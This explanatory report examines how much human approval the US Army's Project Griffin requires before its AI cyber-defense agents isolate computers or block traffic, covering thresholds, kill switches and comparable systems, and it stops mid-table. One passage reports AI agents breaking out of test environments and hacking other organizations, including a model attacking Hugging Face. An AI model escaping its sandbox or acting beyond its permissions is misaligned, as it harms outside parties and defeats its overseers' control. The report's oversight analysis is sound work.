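# Human decision authority over the AI cyber-defense agents of the US Army's Project Griffin

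## What is Project Griffin, and why does the Army want it?

Project Griffin is a US Army pilot program to find AI software that can detect and respond to attacks on the Army's computer networks. The Army opened the program to industry in August 2026 and selected two companies, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, in October. The system the Army wants is called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. In its call for solutions, available in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army described IRON as autonomous and listed cutting off compromised computers and blocking malicious traffic among the actions it should take automatically. The main open question about the program is how many of those actions a person must approve beforehand.

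Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people inside US Army Cyber Command, is separate from Project Griffin. It builds and trains the command's own AI agents, each for the job role of a human specialist, whereas the Army is buying Griffin's system from industry. The two are easy to confuse because the Army's plainest statement about human control concerns Lexington. In August 2026 Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that the command had not let any agent assume risk on its own. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, he was describing the agents his own command had made, not IRON, which did not yet have a builder.

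### Agents, the network and the loop

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, using other programs as tools. The model is often a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) gives everyday examples such as scheduling meetings and booking tickets. In network defense, a chatbot asked about a suspicious login only returns text for somebody to read, while an agent with the right permissions could look up what the account did over the past hour, compare that with alerts from other machines, and disable the account.

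Security software has automated some responses for decades. Antivirus programs, for example, quarantine files that match a known pattern. Engineers write these rules in advance and can say exactly when they will fire. An agent works out at least some of its steps as it goes, so it can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but its behavior is harder to predict.

US Army Cyber Command, or ARCYBER, has led the Army's cyber operations since 2010. It protects the Army's own systems and hacks those of military adversaries. Griffin is part of its defensive work. ARCYBER is also developing an offensive agent program codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, which Biddle described from documents the command had circulated to potential contractors. ECHOTRIBBLE is a separate program, so what is known about its rules doesn't carry over to Griffin.

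Griffin is meant to defend the Army's part of the Department of War Information Network, the US military's worldwide computer network. Older sources call it the Department of Defense Information Network, or DODIN. Soldiers depend on it for communications, movement and daily operations, so a defender who disconnects the wrong machine can cause some of the same disruption as an attacker.

Officials often use two phrases to describe who controls such a system. With a human *in* the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Suppose an agent concludes that an intruder controls a laptop at an Army base. With an analyst in the loop, the agent prepares the command to disconnect the laptop and waits for the analyst's approval. If the analyst is busy with forty other alerts, the intruder keeps control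 of the laptop until the analyst responds. With the analyst on the loop, the agent disconnects the laptop at once and the analyst finds out afterwards. If the supposed intruder was an officer logging in from an unusual place, the analyst can reconnect the laptop, but only after the officer has been cut off.

Officials do not always distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop". Eubank said in August that people are "in and on the loop" every day, as quoted in *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) from AFCEA, an association for military communications and technology. By October he was saying that all of the work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop", according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026). Both remarks concern agents that ARCYBER itself trained.

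### From a tabletop exercise to a call for solutions

Griffin grew out of a meeting on cyber defense that Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber advisor, held with technology executives. Pugh repeated the format of a September 2025 tabletop exercise, a structured discussion in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll had brought about 15 chief executives together for that exercise, which produced Project ARIA, a program that covers AI tools for frontline units, budgeting and supply chains.

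The second exercise took place at the Pentagon on April 27, 2026 and lasted half a day. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) counts 14 senior executives from industry. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, helped to design and moderate the event. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* names twelve of the companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Two more asked to stay anonymous. (Later press coverage sometimes gives the number as 15.)

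The scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific. An adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting its attacks and moving faster than human defenders could respond. Pugh later described the premise as thousands of autonomous attacks arriving at once. The organizers asked the executives how to develop agents that improve defense across the Army's networks, and how to cope with the weaknesses of those networks, which mix old and new equipment that the Army has modernized unevenly. Pugh told the participants that he wanted existing products the Army could adapt, not new requirements.

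The group also discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate completely, according to Axios. "It's not just about augmenting the human," Eubank told reporters afterwards, adding that if it were, the Army would be further behind than it believed. The idea of taking people out of some decisions was therefore present at the program's origin, months before any solicitation. The exercise also examined policy gaps that might hold back adoption, though the U.S. Army account does not list them.

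Pugh's office drew up about 20 possible capabilities after the exercise and cut them to three, which make up the Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems program (ARDS, spelled ARDIS in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*). The first, Project Griffin, is meant to automate the response to attacks. The second would let Panoptic Junction, an existing AI tool that identifies potential threats, act on what it finds, possibly with agents that deceive intruders. The third, on "purple teams" (groups that combine the work of attackers and defenders), would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and vendors.

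Two of the three efforts thus move from software that finds threats to software that acts on them. Pugh announced the Griffin solicitation on August 19 at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia. He said Griffin's agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions.

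In the call for solutions that followed within about two days, the Army instead wrote that IRON will analyze the context and "execute rapid, automated responses" when malicious behavior or abnormal conditions meet specified thresholds. The passage doesn't mention an operator or repeat the phrase "perhaps in the future". The two versions can be reconciled, since a person might set the thresholds and supervise the results, which would loosely count as working in conjunction with a human operator. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* adds that administrators must be able to adjust the thresholds by hand and halt certain pending actions. Still, a company that read only the call would design for automatic action first, while Pugh's wording would lead a listener to expect human participation at the start and autonomy later, if at all.

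### The competition and the people in charge

The Army ran the competition quickly, giving companies until August 27, roughly a week after Pugh's announcement, to submit written briefs. The contest had three phases, and the Army reserved the right to invite no more than seven companies to pitch in the second. It seems not to have applied that limit, since Pugh said the Army narrowed more than 100 submissions to ten companies and then to two (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

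Pugh said on October 12 that the Army would announce the awards that Friday, but the names came out in the last week of the month. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, identified the winners as Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, and World Wide Technology, a company that assembles and integrates technology for large organizations. The pilot has a combined value of $2.6 million, but Harper doesn't say how the money or the work is divided between the two companies. A World Wide Technology executive wrote on LinkedIn that the company would work with Crogl, a security software firm, to connect AI agents with the tools and data that cyber teams already use. He called the result a prototype.

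Amazon Web Services had taken part in the April exercise, but World Wide Technology is not among the twelve participants Axios named. No public source indicates that attendance counted in the selection, and the field of more than 100 submissions was much larger than the group at the Pentagon exercise.

Griffin is a $2.6 million test of whether the idea works, and defending the Army's whole network would cost far more. Cost was still a concern from the beginning. AI vendors usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent that reads security alerts all day uses many of them. Wayne Sok, whose office handles the purchase, warned companies in August not to bring a pilot that looks great but carries "an inflated cost at the end". One inference, which Sok did not draw, is that the price of tokens could also affect how the system makes decisions, because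 checking an alert more thoroughly before acting on it generally takes more tokens.

Several offices share the program. *Cyber Overmatch* (Bergmann, 2026), a set of Army conference slides, lists the two managers' names and appointment dates.

| Role in Project Griffin | Office | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Issued the call for solutions | Army Contracting Command, Aberdeen Proving Ground | Not named |
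| Manages the purchase | Project Manager Cyber Warfare | Col. David Bergmann, since July 2026 |
| Manages defensive products | Product Manager Defensive Cyber Warfare | Wayne Sok, since June 2026 |
| Advises the Army secretary and chief of staff | Principal Cyber Advisor | Brandon Pugh |
| Will run the system | Task Force Secure, within ARCYBER | A lieutenant colonel, not named |

Pugh has spoken publicly about Griffin more than anyone else, but he is an adviser. When he says that agents will work alongside a human operator, he is describing an intention, and the people who will operate IRON do not report to him. They belong to Task Force Secure, which Eubank commands. Eubank also commands Task Force Lexington and might well apply the same rule to both units. He has not said so publicly, so treating his August statement as the policy for Griffin is a guess, though a reasonable one.

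Press accounts have mostly kept the two efforts separate. Lawrence covers both in one article and clearly distinguishes them, and Ceder writes only about the agents that ARCYBER trains. The most likely source of confusion is TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*, which covers only Task Force Lexington and never names Griffin. According to its headline, humans keep control over "the risks machines cannot handle alone". This implies that machines handle some other risks alone, whereas Eubank had said that people were accountable for all of them. The article concludes that agents do not control operational decisions in the Army's approach as a whole. A reader who applies that conclusion to Griffin will be surprised by the call for solutions, in which the Army asks for automatic action.

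As of early December 2026, the latest public news of the program is Harper's report of October 28, and no test results are public. After the April exercise, the Army spoke of piloting promising tools within 30 to 90 days. If the Griffin pilot began with the award and keeps to that range, it will end by late January 2027.

### The case for speed

The Army says it needs Griffin because its sensors generate more alerts than analysts can work through. It argues that the delay gives intruders time to exploit a weakness, and that attackers who use AI are shortening the time available to respond. At TechNet Augusta, Sok said the Army responds to threats "at the human speed" and added, "We need it to do it at the machine speed."

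ARCYBER's experience supports the claim about data. The command collects network data in a system called Gabriel Nimbus, and *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) quotes one of its officers, Capt. Ryan Brown, on the difficulty of making sense of so much data fast enough to be useful. ARCYBER's solution was NimbusAI, which finds likely threats and presents them to a soldier. According to Brown, the soldier now assesses a threat that the software has already identified and decides how to intercept it, instead of searching through the data.

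NimbusAI eases the overload and leaves the decision with a person, so an excess of data alone justifies automating only the search for threats. To justify automating the response, the Army also has to show that a person takes too long to assess an identified threat and approve an action. In its call for solutions, the Army asserts that delay creates "a critical window of vulnerability", but it does not say how long that window is or how long its analysts take.

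The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first entry and their move to another machine on the same network. For criminal intrusions, it reported an average of 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. The figures come from real intrusions, but on the networks of CrowdStrike's customers rather than the military's, and most of the intruders were people with ordinary hacking tools. An analyst who is awake and has a short queue can approve isolating a computer well within 29 minutes, but nobody can do it reliably in 27 seconds. The averages therefore support a faster process, and only the extreme cases strictly require action without prior approval. Only the Army could say how common such cases are on its networks.

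AI also did most of the work in at least one well-documented attack. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points, for instance to approve the move from scouting a target to attacking it. The case makes the April scenario more credible, though it was far smaller than thousands of simultaneous attacks, and the attackers kept people involved in the decisions they considered important.

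The most prominent incidents of 2026 were accidents. Several AI companies disclosed that agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked other organizations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sok called that incident a "reality check" and asked his audience to imagine someone using the same abilities to do harm on purpose. The incident is fair evidence about attackers, since it shows that current models can carry out an intrusion without a person directing each step. But these models were also agents acting in ways their owners had not intended, and IRON will consist of agents too.

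Other official statements about speed are harder to evaluate. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for communications and networks, said that adversaries already operate at machine speed, but gave no figure. Eubank said in April that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had "arrived today". In October he said, as Ceder reports, that an agent had finished in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If accurate, that is a very large gain, but the work was analysis, where an agent's mistake does not itself change anything on the network. It is not evidence of how well an agent chooses which computers to disconnect.

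Speed also creates a risk, which the Army's buyers have acknowledged. An agent that can block traffic and isolate machines needs broad permissions on the network, and an intruder who takes over the agent gains those permissions. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," Sok told the companies, according to DefenseScoop. Sutton (2026) raised a similar concern for the Pentagon in written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee six days before the April exercise, warning that attackers can compromise an AI model at any stage, from its training data to its deployment. The testimony also raised the possibility of automating cyber work "in lower risk areas". That is a narrower goal than operating at machine speed everywhere, so the case for Griffin depends on how the Army sorts IRON's possible actions by risk.

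## How would the system turn an alert into a defensive action?

In its call for solutions, the Army listed what IRON must do and left the design to the companies. IRON takes in security alerts from the Army's sensors, adds context, and separates real attacks from false positives (harmless activity that looked like an attack). If the result meets thresholds that administrators have set, IRON sends a command to another security tool, which carries it out. IRON then records the action in a service ticket.

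### From an alert to a decision

An alert is a short message from a sensor that something looks wrong, such as one account logging in from two countries within an hour. The Army has not named the sensors that will feed IRON, but many alerts probably come from software already on its computers. *Army Endpoint Security Solution 2.0* (2025), a fact sheet from ECS, the contractor that manages this software, lists 750,000 desktops, servers and virtual machines and 1.5 million blocked malicious events a month. That is about 50,000 events a day, too many for people to approve one by one, so the Army's computers must already block many of them automatically. Griffin would extend automation to the cases that existing tools flag but do not resolve.

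Deciding whether an alert is a real attack takes context. An administrator scanning the network at night can look exactly like an intruder exploring it until someone finds the maintenance request. An agent could look up that request, the computer's usual behavior and what other sensors recorded at the same time. In IC News' reprint of the call, the Army describes IRON as a "context filter", which suggests the Army sees this step as the core of the system.

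Public descriptions differ on what the thresholds control. In the call, IRON analyzes the context and responds only after suspicious behavior meets a threshold. DefenseScoop describes "confidence thresholds" that determine the level of response. These could well be separate settings, one for when IRON starts to examine something and another for the confidence required before it acts. If only the first exists, IRON would have no fixed confidence requirement for its final decision.

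In the last step, IRON would create or update a service ticket, an entry in the software that technical staff use to track their work. The Army wants this done for every action taken, as an audit trail. Read literally, that requirement leaves out alerts on which IRON takes no action. If an agent dismissed a real attack as a false positive, reviewers might find no ticket explaining why. The full solicitation may cover this case, but neither IC News nor DefenseScoop mentions it.

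### The tools that carry out the commands

To disconnect a computer, IRON would send a command to a policy enforcement point, an existing security tool that would carry it out. The term comes from zero trust, a security model in which no user, device or program gets access merely because it is already inside the network. *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, zero trust guidance from the National Security Agency, separates the enforcement point from the decision point, which is the role IRON would take. In one of the guidance's scenarios, the decision point detects an unusual pattern in a user's access and instructs the enforcement point to end the connection.

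DefenseScoop names Tychon and Microsoft Defender as examples of enforcement points. Tychon is mainly a tool for finding and repairing weaknesses. According to Tychon, ECS installed the Tychon sensor on every Army endpoint, and analysts can query one computer or all of them at once for information such as missing patches or traces of an attack. Tychon's *Use Case Overview* (2025) says the tool can also quarantine outdated operating systems.

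Defender can intervene more forcefully. DefenseScoop calls it an antivirus tool, but ECS lists Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a larger product that also investigates and responds to attacks. Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* documents the commands that another program can send to it. They include isolating a computer, restricting which applications may run, scanning for malware, and stopping and quarantining a file. Other commands reverse the isolation and the application restriction. The list also includes "live response", which runs a sequence of further commands on the machine. An agent limited to the other commands could not invent a new way to interfere with a laptop, so IRON's limits depend on which commands the Army permits it to use.

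Programs send such commands through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program accepts from another. The Army wants IRON to follow open API standards, which any company can use. Sok, the product manager, said Griffin will combine multiple solutions, and open standards would make it easier to connect them or replace one later.

Zero trust would apply to IRON as well as to the people on the network. NSA extends its access rules to "non-person entities" and recommends denying access unless a rule grants it. Defender should therefore reject an isolation command from a program that an intruder has disguised as IRON. But checking the sender's identity won't catch a command that an intruder has tricked the real IRON into sending.

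### The response functions known so far

DefenseScoop reports that IRON's commands cover seven functions "for now", but names only two, temporary firewall blocks and patching. In the call, the Army gives isolating hosts and blocking malicious traffic as examples. Blocking traffic may be the same function as the temporary firewall blocks, so three or four of the seven are publicly known.

| Response | What it does | What it can disrupt |
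|---|---|---|
| Isolating a computer | Cuts its network connections, usually leaving a link to the security service | The user's email, shared files and other network services |
| Blocking malicious traffic | Stops connections to or from a chosen address or of a chosen kind | Legitimate services that use the same address |
| Temporary firewall block | Blocks traffic for a limited time | The same services, until the block expires |
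| Patching | Installs an update that removes a weakness | Systems that must restart or that don't work with the update |

Isolation is the harshest of these actions for the user, but a mistake affects only one machine. A mistaken traffic block can affect many more. *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, documentation from the security company Red Canary, describes a command that bans an internet address across an entire organization. Many unrelated websites can share one address, so a wrong block could interrupt work on thousands of computers that had nothing to do with the incident.

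Patching closes a weakness an intruder might use but does not remove an intruder who is already inside. It can also take working systems offline. NIST, the US standards agency, notes this risk and adds that many organizations struggle to test patches before installing them. Its guidance lists isolating systems as one emergency option when an organization cannot patch.

The remaining functions might involve deception. Harper reports that in October Pugh spoke of tools to "detect, divert and deceive threat actors". But Pugh had earlier linked deception agents to Panoptic Junction, so the remark is weak evidence about IRON.

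### An illustration: a laptop contacts a suspicious server

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A captain at an Army base opens an email attachment. The attachment starts a legitimate Windows utility, which contacts a server that no Army computer has contacted before. Defender then raises an alert.

IRON receives the alert and gathers context. Defender's records show which program opened the connection, and a Tychon query shows whether other computers hold the same attachment. IRON finds that only this laptop is contacting the server and that the connection began seconds after the captain opened the attachment. If the cause were harmless, such as a new application the Army had installed overnight, hundreds of laptops might be contacting the application maker's server for the first time. IRON estimates an 85 percent chance of an attack.

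Administrators have set a threshold of 80 percent for a temporary firewall block and 95 percent for isolation. IRON therefore instructs a firewall to block the server's address for an hour, and opens a ticket with the alert, the evidence and the command. Two minutes later the utility tries to connect to a second unfamiliar server. IRON raises its estimate to 97 percent and sends Defender the command to isolate the laptop. The captain loses access to email and shared files, but Defender stays connected so that analysts can examine the laptop. IRON updates the ticket. An analyst then reads it, removes the malicious program and reconnects the laptop.

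The Army could require a person's approval before either command. That might matter if the attachment was a harmless form from a new supplier and the captain was using the laptop to coordinate fuel deliveries, because IRON would then have interrupted the deliveries needlessly. The security alerts alone would not show what the captain was doing, so IRON would need another record of how important the laptop was that morning.

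Microsoft describes a real attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, that also misused a legitimate Windows utility. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first alert, without anyone's approval. Most of that time, 102 seconds, passed before Defender settled on isolation. It took another 14 seconds to start the procedure and 12 to carry it out. Microsoft chose this case to promote the feature, yet the response was still slower than the 27-second breakout that CrowdStrike recorded in 2025. Removing the human approval step would not by itself have stopped that intruder in time.

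In the QNET case, it is also unclear what IRON would add, since Defender can already isolate a workstation automatically. IRON would most likely add the ability to combine alerts from many companies' products, choose among several enforcement points and apply thresholds that the Army controls. The Army hasn't said whether it uses Defender's automatic isolation, or how IRON would avoid conflicting with it.

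### Fixed scripts and earlier designs for agents

The older approach to automated response is security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software, which follows a "playbook", a fixed list of steps that engineers write for each type of incident. ECS's diagram of the Army's endpoint system includes a SOAR layer, and NSA tells military organizations to buy and install such tools. A playbook for the captain's laptop might block any address on a list of known malicious servers and open a ticket. The server in the example is new and not on any list, so the playbook would not run. A broader playbook that isolated every computer contacting an unfamiliar server would catch it, but would also disconnect hundreds of laptops the morning after the Army installed a new application.

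An agent could tell the two situations apart by looking for the installation record, but it might not do so every time. A playbook always produces the same response to the same alert.

*IRSDA* (Panigrahi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which agents use a language model to work out a response but must obey fixed rules of engagement. Each agent handles one type of component, such as web servers or network switches. It retrieves records from a knowledge graph, a database that stores how machines, settings and events are related. The same database holds the rules on when a response may begin and which actions are too dangerous to take. The team demonstrated the design on one web application, a much smaller system than the Army's network. Griffin's requirements imply a similar division, in which people set the thresholds and the available commands and agents interpret the evidence.

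*Active Cyber Defense*, a Defense Department concept that predates current AI models, divided the work into sensing, sense-making, decision-making and automated response. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (2025), which had a contributor from the Naval Postgraduate School, describes a prototype that sends standard security measures across military networks from one central program. The prototype can isolate part of a network and then verify that the measure took effect. Its designers tested it with simulated attacks and described the existing process as largely manual and error-prone.

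A NATO research group proposed a more ambitious plan. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a general design for an agent that would run on a single military platform, such as a vehicle or drone, and fight malware there. The US Army Research Laboratory published the report, though not as official Army policy. The agent's five main functions are sensing its surroundings, planning and choosing actions, carrying them out, collaborating with other agents, and learning.

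The group wanted autonomy for a different reason from Griffin's. It expected an enemy to jam communications, so that a vehicle could not send its data to a distant center and wait for instructions. IRON, as the Army describes it, needs that kind of connection because it collects alerts from many sensors and sends commands to tools across the network, so it suits office computers at a base better than a vehicle under jamming.

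The 2019 blueprint also limited destructive actions, such as deleting software, to the computer where the agent resided, and allowed them only under rules of engagement. Kott and colleagues accepted that the agent might still "break" a friendly computer, and argued that commanders must weigh that risk against the harm an enemy would do if the agent did not act. Their rule would confine the damage from a wrong deletion to one computer, but IRON would act on many computers from a shared system, so a single error in its reasoning could repeat across all of them. Public accounts of the solicitation mention no cap on how many machines IRON may isolate at once.

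### What the two companies have disclosed

World Wide Technology is building connections with Crogl that will let the agents reach their tools through APIs and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside software and data. Keith Linenberger, the executive who announced the connections, did not explain in his post how the agents will judge an alert. Amazon Web Services has published nothing about its design, and neither winner's press office answered Harper's request for comment by publication.

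World Wide Technology's *The Speed Problem* gives more detail about the company's general approach. It presents ARGUS, a framework for automated response that the company offers to organizations in general. When a sensor detects a threat, ARGUS queries all relevant sources at once and gives them about five seconds to answer. Missing answers lower its confidence, which can lead to a milder response. On a computer, it tries stopping a program or quarantining a file before fully isolating the machine.

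ARGUS also requires a second source of data to confirm that each action worked, because a tool can report success while the attacker is still connected. WWT suggests confirming isolation by checking that the computer's regular signal has stopped. With Defender, the check would have to use a signal other than the computer's connection to Defender, which stays active during isolation.

WWT warns that it takes over a year to connect all the systems involved and reach the first autonomous action, but that simpler responses, such as ending a suspicious user's session, are possible within months. The Army has a head start because Defender and Tychon already run on its computers, but a 30-to-90-day pilot is more likely to test a few responses than all seven functions.

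The framework assigns detection and containment to machines, and investigation and repair to people. Isolation and traffic blocks are containment, so the framework would automate them. Patching is repair, but the Army includes it among the seven functions that IRON's agents can trigger. Either Griffin will go beyond the automation that one of its vendors recommends, or the Army intends to keep a person involved in at least some of those functions.

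## Which actions can run on their own, and which need a person's approval?

No public document shows which actions IRON may take alone and which need a person's approval. In the call reprinted by IC News, the Army asks for automatic actions, such as isolating computers and blocking malicious traffic, with thresholds that administrators can adjust. IRON will therefore probably isolate some computers and block some traffic without approval, with the number depending on settings the Army has not disclosed.

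### What the Army has said so far

DefenseScoop has published the fullest public account of the rules. Besides the confidence thresholds, it mentions "higher tiers", which suggests that the Army sorts responses by how serious they are and how closely people control them. It doesn't report how many tiers exist or where the seven functions belong. The Army may define the tiers in the full solicitation, which it posted on SAM.gov, the federal contracting website. Press coverage includes no such definitions and no answers to bidders' questions.

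According to DefenseScoop, administrators need a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds. This suggests that those actions go ahead unless somebody intervenes, because if a person had to approve each one, withholding approval would be enough to stop it. IRON might announce, for example, that it will isolate a server in 60 seconds, and then do so if no one objects. A human would then be on the loop, with a short delay in which to intervene, even for serious actions.

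This reading is based on a reporter's paraphrase of one requirement. "Pending" could also describe commands waiting in a queue after a person has approved them. The call's wording about automatic execution is stronger evidence, but it covers only the two examples and doesn't rule out an approval step for particular computers.

Pugh's public remarks suggest more human involvement, at least at first. He said in August that agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator", and perhaps later autonomously, but he did not explain what the operator would do. His phrase could describe an analyst who approves every isolation or one who reads the tickets an hour later. AFCEA reports that Pugh also told the audience the Army wanted companies to help it think through "the art of the possible", so the Army may not have decided by then how to divide the work between agents and operators.

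Pugh's emphasis has varied. In April, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, he said the military was already very good at using AI for detection and now needed agents that could also respond. The article describes him as wanting AI to act autonomously to stop a breach. In October, when the Army announced the two winners, Harper quoted a statement in which Pugh promised to scale "network defense and disruption" but did not mention an operator. The press statement was short, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

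Requiring approval for every action would make it harder, though not impossible, to reach the speed the Army wants. If an agent gathers the evidence in ten seconds and an analyst takes five more to approve the action, the two are still much faster than an analyst working alone, as long as an analyst is free.

### Human authority as a setting

A threshold determines the cases in which IRON may act, but the Army must also choose what IRON does in the rest. It could do nothing, try a milder response or send the case to an analyst, and a person decides only if the case goes to an analyst.

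Suppose the Army chooses that arrangement for isolating laptops and, to use invented numbers, IRON examines 200 alerts in one day for which isolation might be the right response. It is at least 95 percent confident of an attack in 30 of them, between 80 and 95 percent confident in 70, and less confident in the other 100. With the threshold at 95 percent, IRON isolates 30 laptops by itself and analysts decide the other 170 cases. If an administrator lowers the threshold to 80 percent, IRON isolates 100 laptops and analysts decide the other 100 cases. This moves 70 decisions a day from people to the agent without changing the software or the contract.

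Both stages of Pugh's description could therefore run on one system. The Army could begin with thresholds so high that IRON almost always has to request approval, then lower them until it almost never does. This is useful for a pilot program because operators could lower the thresholds as they see how often the agent is right, and raise them within minutes of a bad mistake, without waiting for a company to rewrite anything.

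The same flexibility weakens any promise about human control. If an official tells Congress that analysts approve nearly all isolations, a changed threshold may make that statement wrong by the evening. Changing a written policy usually involves lawyers, commanders and a new document, but one person may be able to change a threshold on a web page, even when the effect on the network is larger.

After the April exercise, Pugh asked whether the level of human involvement should depend on the situation, and suggested that in a conflict "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". Eubank said he had told his team that they probably needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". Breaking Defense took these remarks as the beginning of a policy that might give agents more autonomy in wartime, but the Army has not published one. Adjustable thresholds would make such a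 policy simple to apply, since administrators could store one set of values for peacetime and another for conflict.

In wartime, it would be safer to lower the thresholds for ordinary office machines and keep them high, or raise them, for computers that a current operation depends on than to lower every threshold by the same amount. There is a reasonable case for looser settings because attacks are more frequent, so a suspicious event is more likely to be a real attack, and analysts have less time for each alert. But mistakes can also do more harm. Wrongly disconnecting a supply officer's laptop is a nuisance during a quiet week but might delay ammunition during a battle. An enemy who understood IRON would also have a reason to provoke such mistakes by making healthy Army computers look compromised so that the Army's own defenses disconnected them.

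### Who may change the thresholds

DefenseScoop reports that Pentagon and Army administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the thresholds, but doesn't give their rank or office. In computing, an administrator is anyone with permission to change a system's settings, so this could be a contractor or a junior soldier rather than the officer responsible for the network. The likeliest candidates are in Task Force Secure, which will run IRON. Including the Pentagon suggests that officials outside the Army could also change the thresholds, in which case somebody has to decide whose threshold applies when they disagree.

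ARCYBER has a more formal procedure for the agents it trains itself. According to Ceder, personnel watch an agent perform routine tasks, and then a governance board within the command decides whether it may continue without human intervention. Lawrence reports that Task Force Lexington's agents first worked in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and gradually moved onto the Army's network. Eubank described the task as learning how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

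If the same board controlled IRON's thresholds, lowering one would at least take a group decision, but the Army has not said that the board will control them. The board's method also fits IRON imperfectly, because the board approves an agent for a task, while a threshold sorts individual cases within a task. If the board approved the isolation of office laptops once and let the operators set the threshold, it would have little influence over how many laptops IRON isolated.

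The balance can also shift without anyone changing the settings. IRON's confidence estimates will presumably come at least partly from AI models, which companies update often. If a new model gives 96 percent to cases that the old one rated at 90, IRON will isolate more computers at the same 95 percent threshold. This shift wouldn't appear in a log of threshold changes. The Army could catch the problem by running the new version on old alerts before letting it act. Axios reported in April that ARCYBER planned to pilot AI tools in its internal testing lab, which would be a natural place to run these tests.

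Auditing therefore has to cover more than the thresholds. A useful record would include who changed a threshold and why, which version of the model was running, and how many actions IRON took on its own before and after the change. The action counts are the most informative because they measure how much authority the agent actually has.

### How other systems draw the line

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint is a useful comparison because IRON may send commands to it. Microsoft's documentation describes five automation levels for cleaning up after Defender finds a malicious file. At the highest level, Defender removes or quarantines the file without asking. At the lowest, it takes no automated action. The three levels in between differ mainly in where the file is:

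- Defender asks for approval before acting on any file.
- Defender acts alone on files in temporary locations, such as a downloads folder, and asks about the rest.
- Defender asks only about files in the operating system's own folders.

A file's location is a rough but sensible guide to the harm deleting it could cause. Deleting a downloaded attachment rarely breaks anything, while deleting a Windows file can stop a computer from starting. Administrators assign an automation level to each group of devices, so an organization can let Defender clean its laptops automatically but require approval on its servers.

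These levels apply to files. In the QNET case, a different feature, automatic attack disruption, isolated a computer. Microsoft has developed a narrower form of containment for domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's logins. It blocks the intruder's activity but lets ordinary logins continue. A narrower action like this can make approval less necessary, because a mistake disrupts less.

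An older approach comes from Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), a project that the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency began in 2014. Its developers encouraged organizations to start by automating "low-regret" actions, which do little harm if the alert turns out to be false. A typical example is blocking an internet address that nobody in the organization has ever visited, since almost nobody would notice the block if the address were harmless.

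Ranking actions by regret can give a different order from ranking them by confidence. A defender who is only 60 percent sure that the unvisited address is malicious can still block it with little regret. A defender who is 95 percent sure that an intruder controls the payroll server might hesitate to disconnect it the day before payday. But regret is difficult to judge because it depends on the future. An address that nobody visited last year might belong to a supplier whose contract starts tomorrow.

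IACD's reference architecture also has separate procedures for adding a tool that carries out commands and for adding a response action. This separation would suit Griffin, whose list of functions may grow. If the Army gave IRON an eighth function through Defender, the Army would already trust Defender but would still need to decide how much approval the new action required.

OSSEC, an open-source program that detects intrusions on individual computers, runs a response automatically when an event reaches a set severity level. Each detection rule has a level on a scale that runs to 15. For each automatic response, an administrator sets the minimum level in a configuration file and can add a time limit after which OSSEC reverses the response. A standard example blocks an address for 600 seconds whenever a rule of level 6 or higher fires. If the administrator raises the minimum to 10, events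 at levels 6 to 9 no longer trigger the block.

OSSEC has no approval step in this process, so events below the cutoff are only logged for someone to read. Its levels rate how serious an event would be, while Griffin's thresholds are based on how likely the agent is to be right. An agent might have very high confidence that a laptop has a trivial problem, but only moderate confidence that a spy controls a server.

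None of these approaches relies on confidence alone. If Griffin's tiers work similarly, an action's seriousness would determine its tier, and the agent's confidence would determine whether it may act within that tier.

### Where Griffin's known actions might fall

The table below applies these ideas to the actions that the Army or the press has described. Its divisions are inferred from comparable systems, not taken from Army policy, and the Army's may differ. A "command server" is a server that runs the software a headquarters uses to direct its units.

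| Action | Can the Army reverse it? | Users affected | Harm if wrong | Approval it would probably need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
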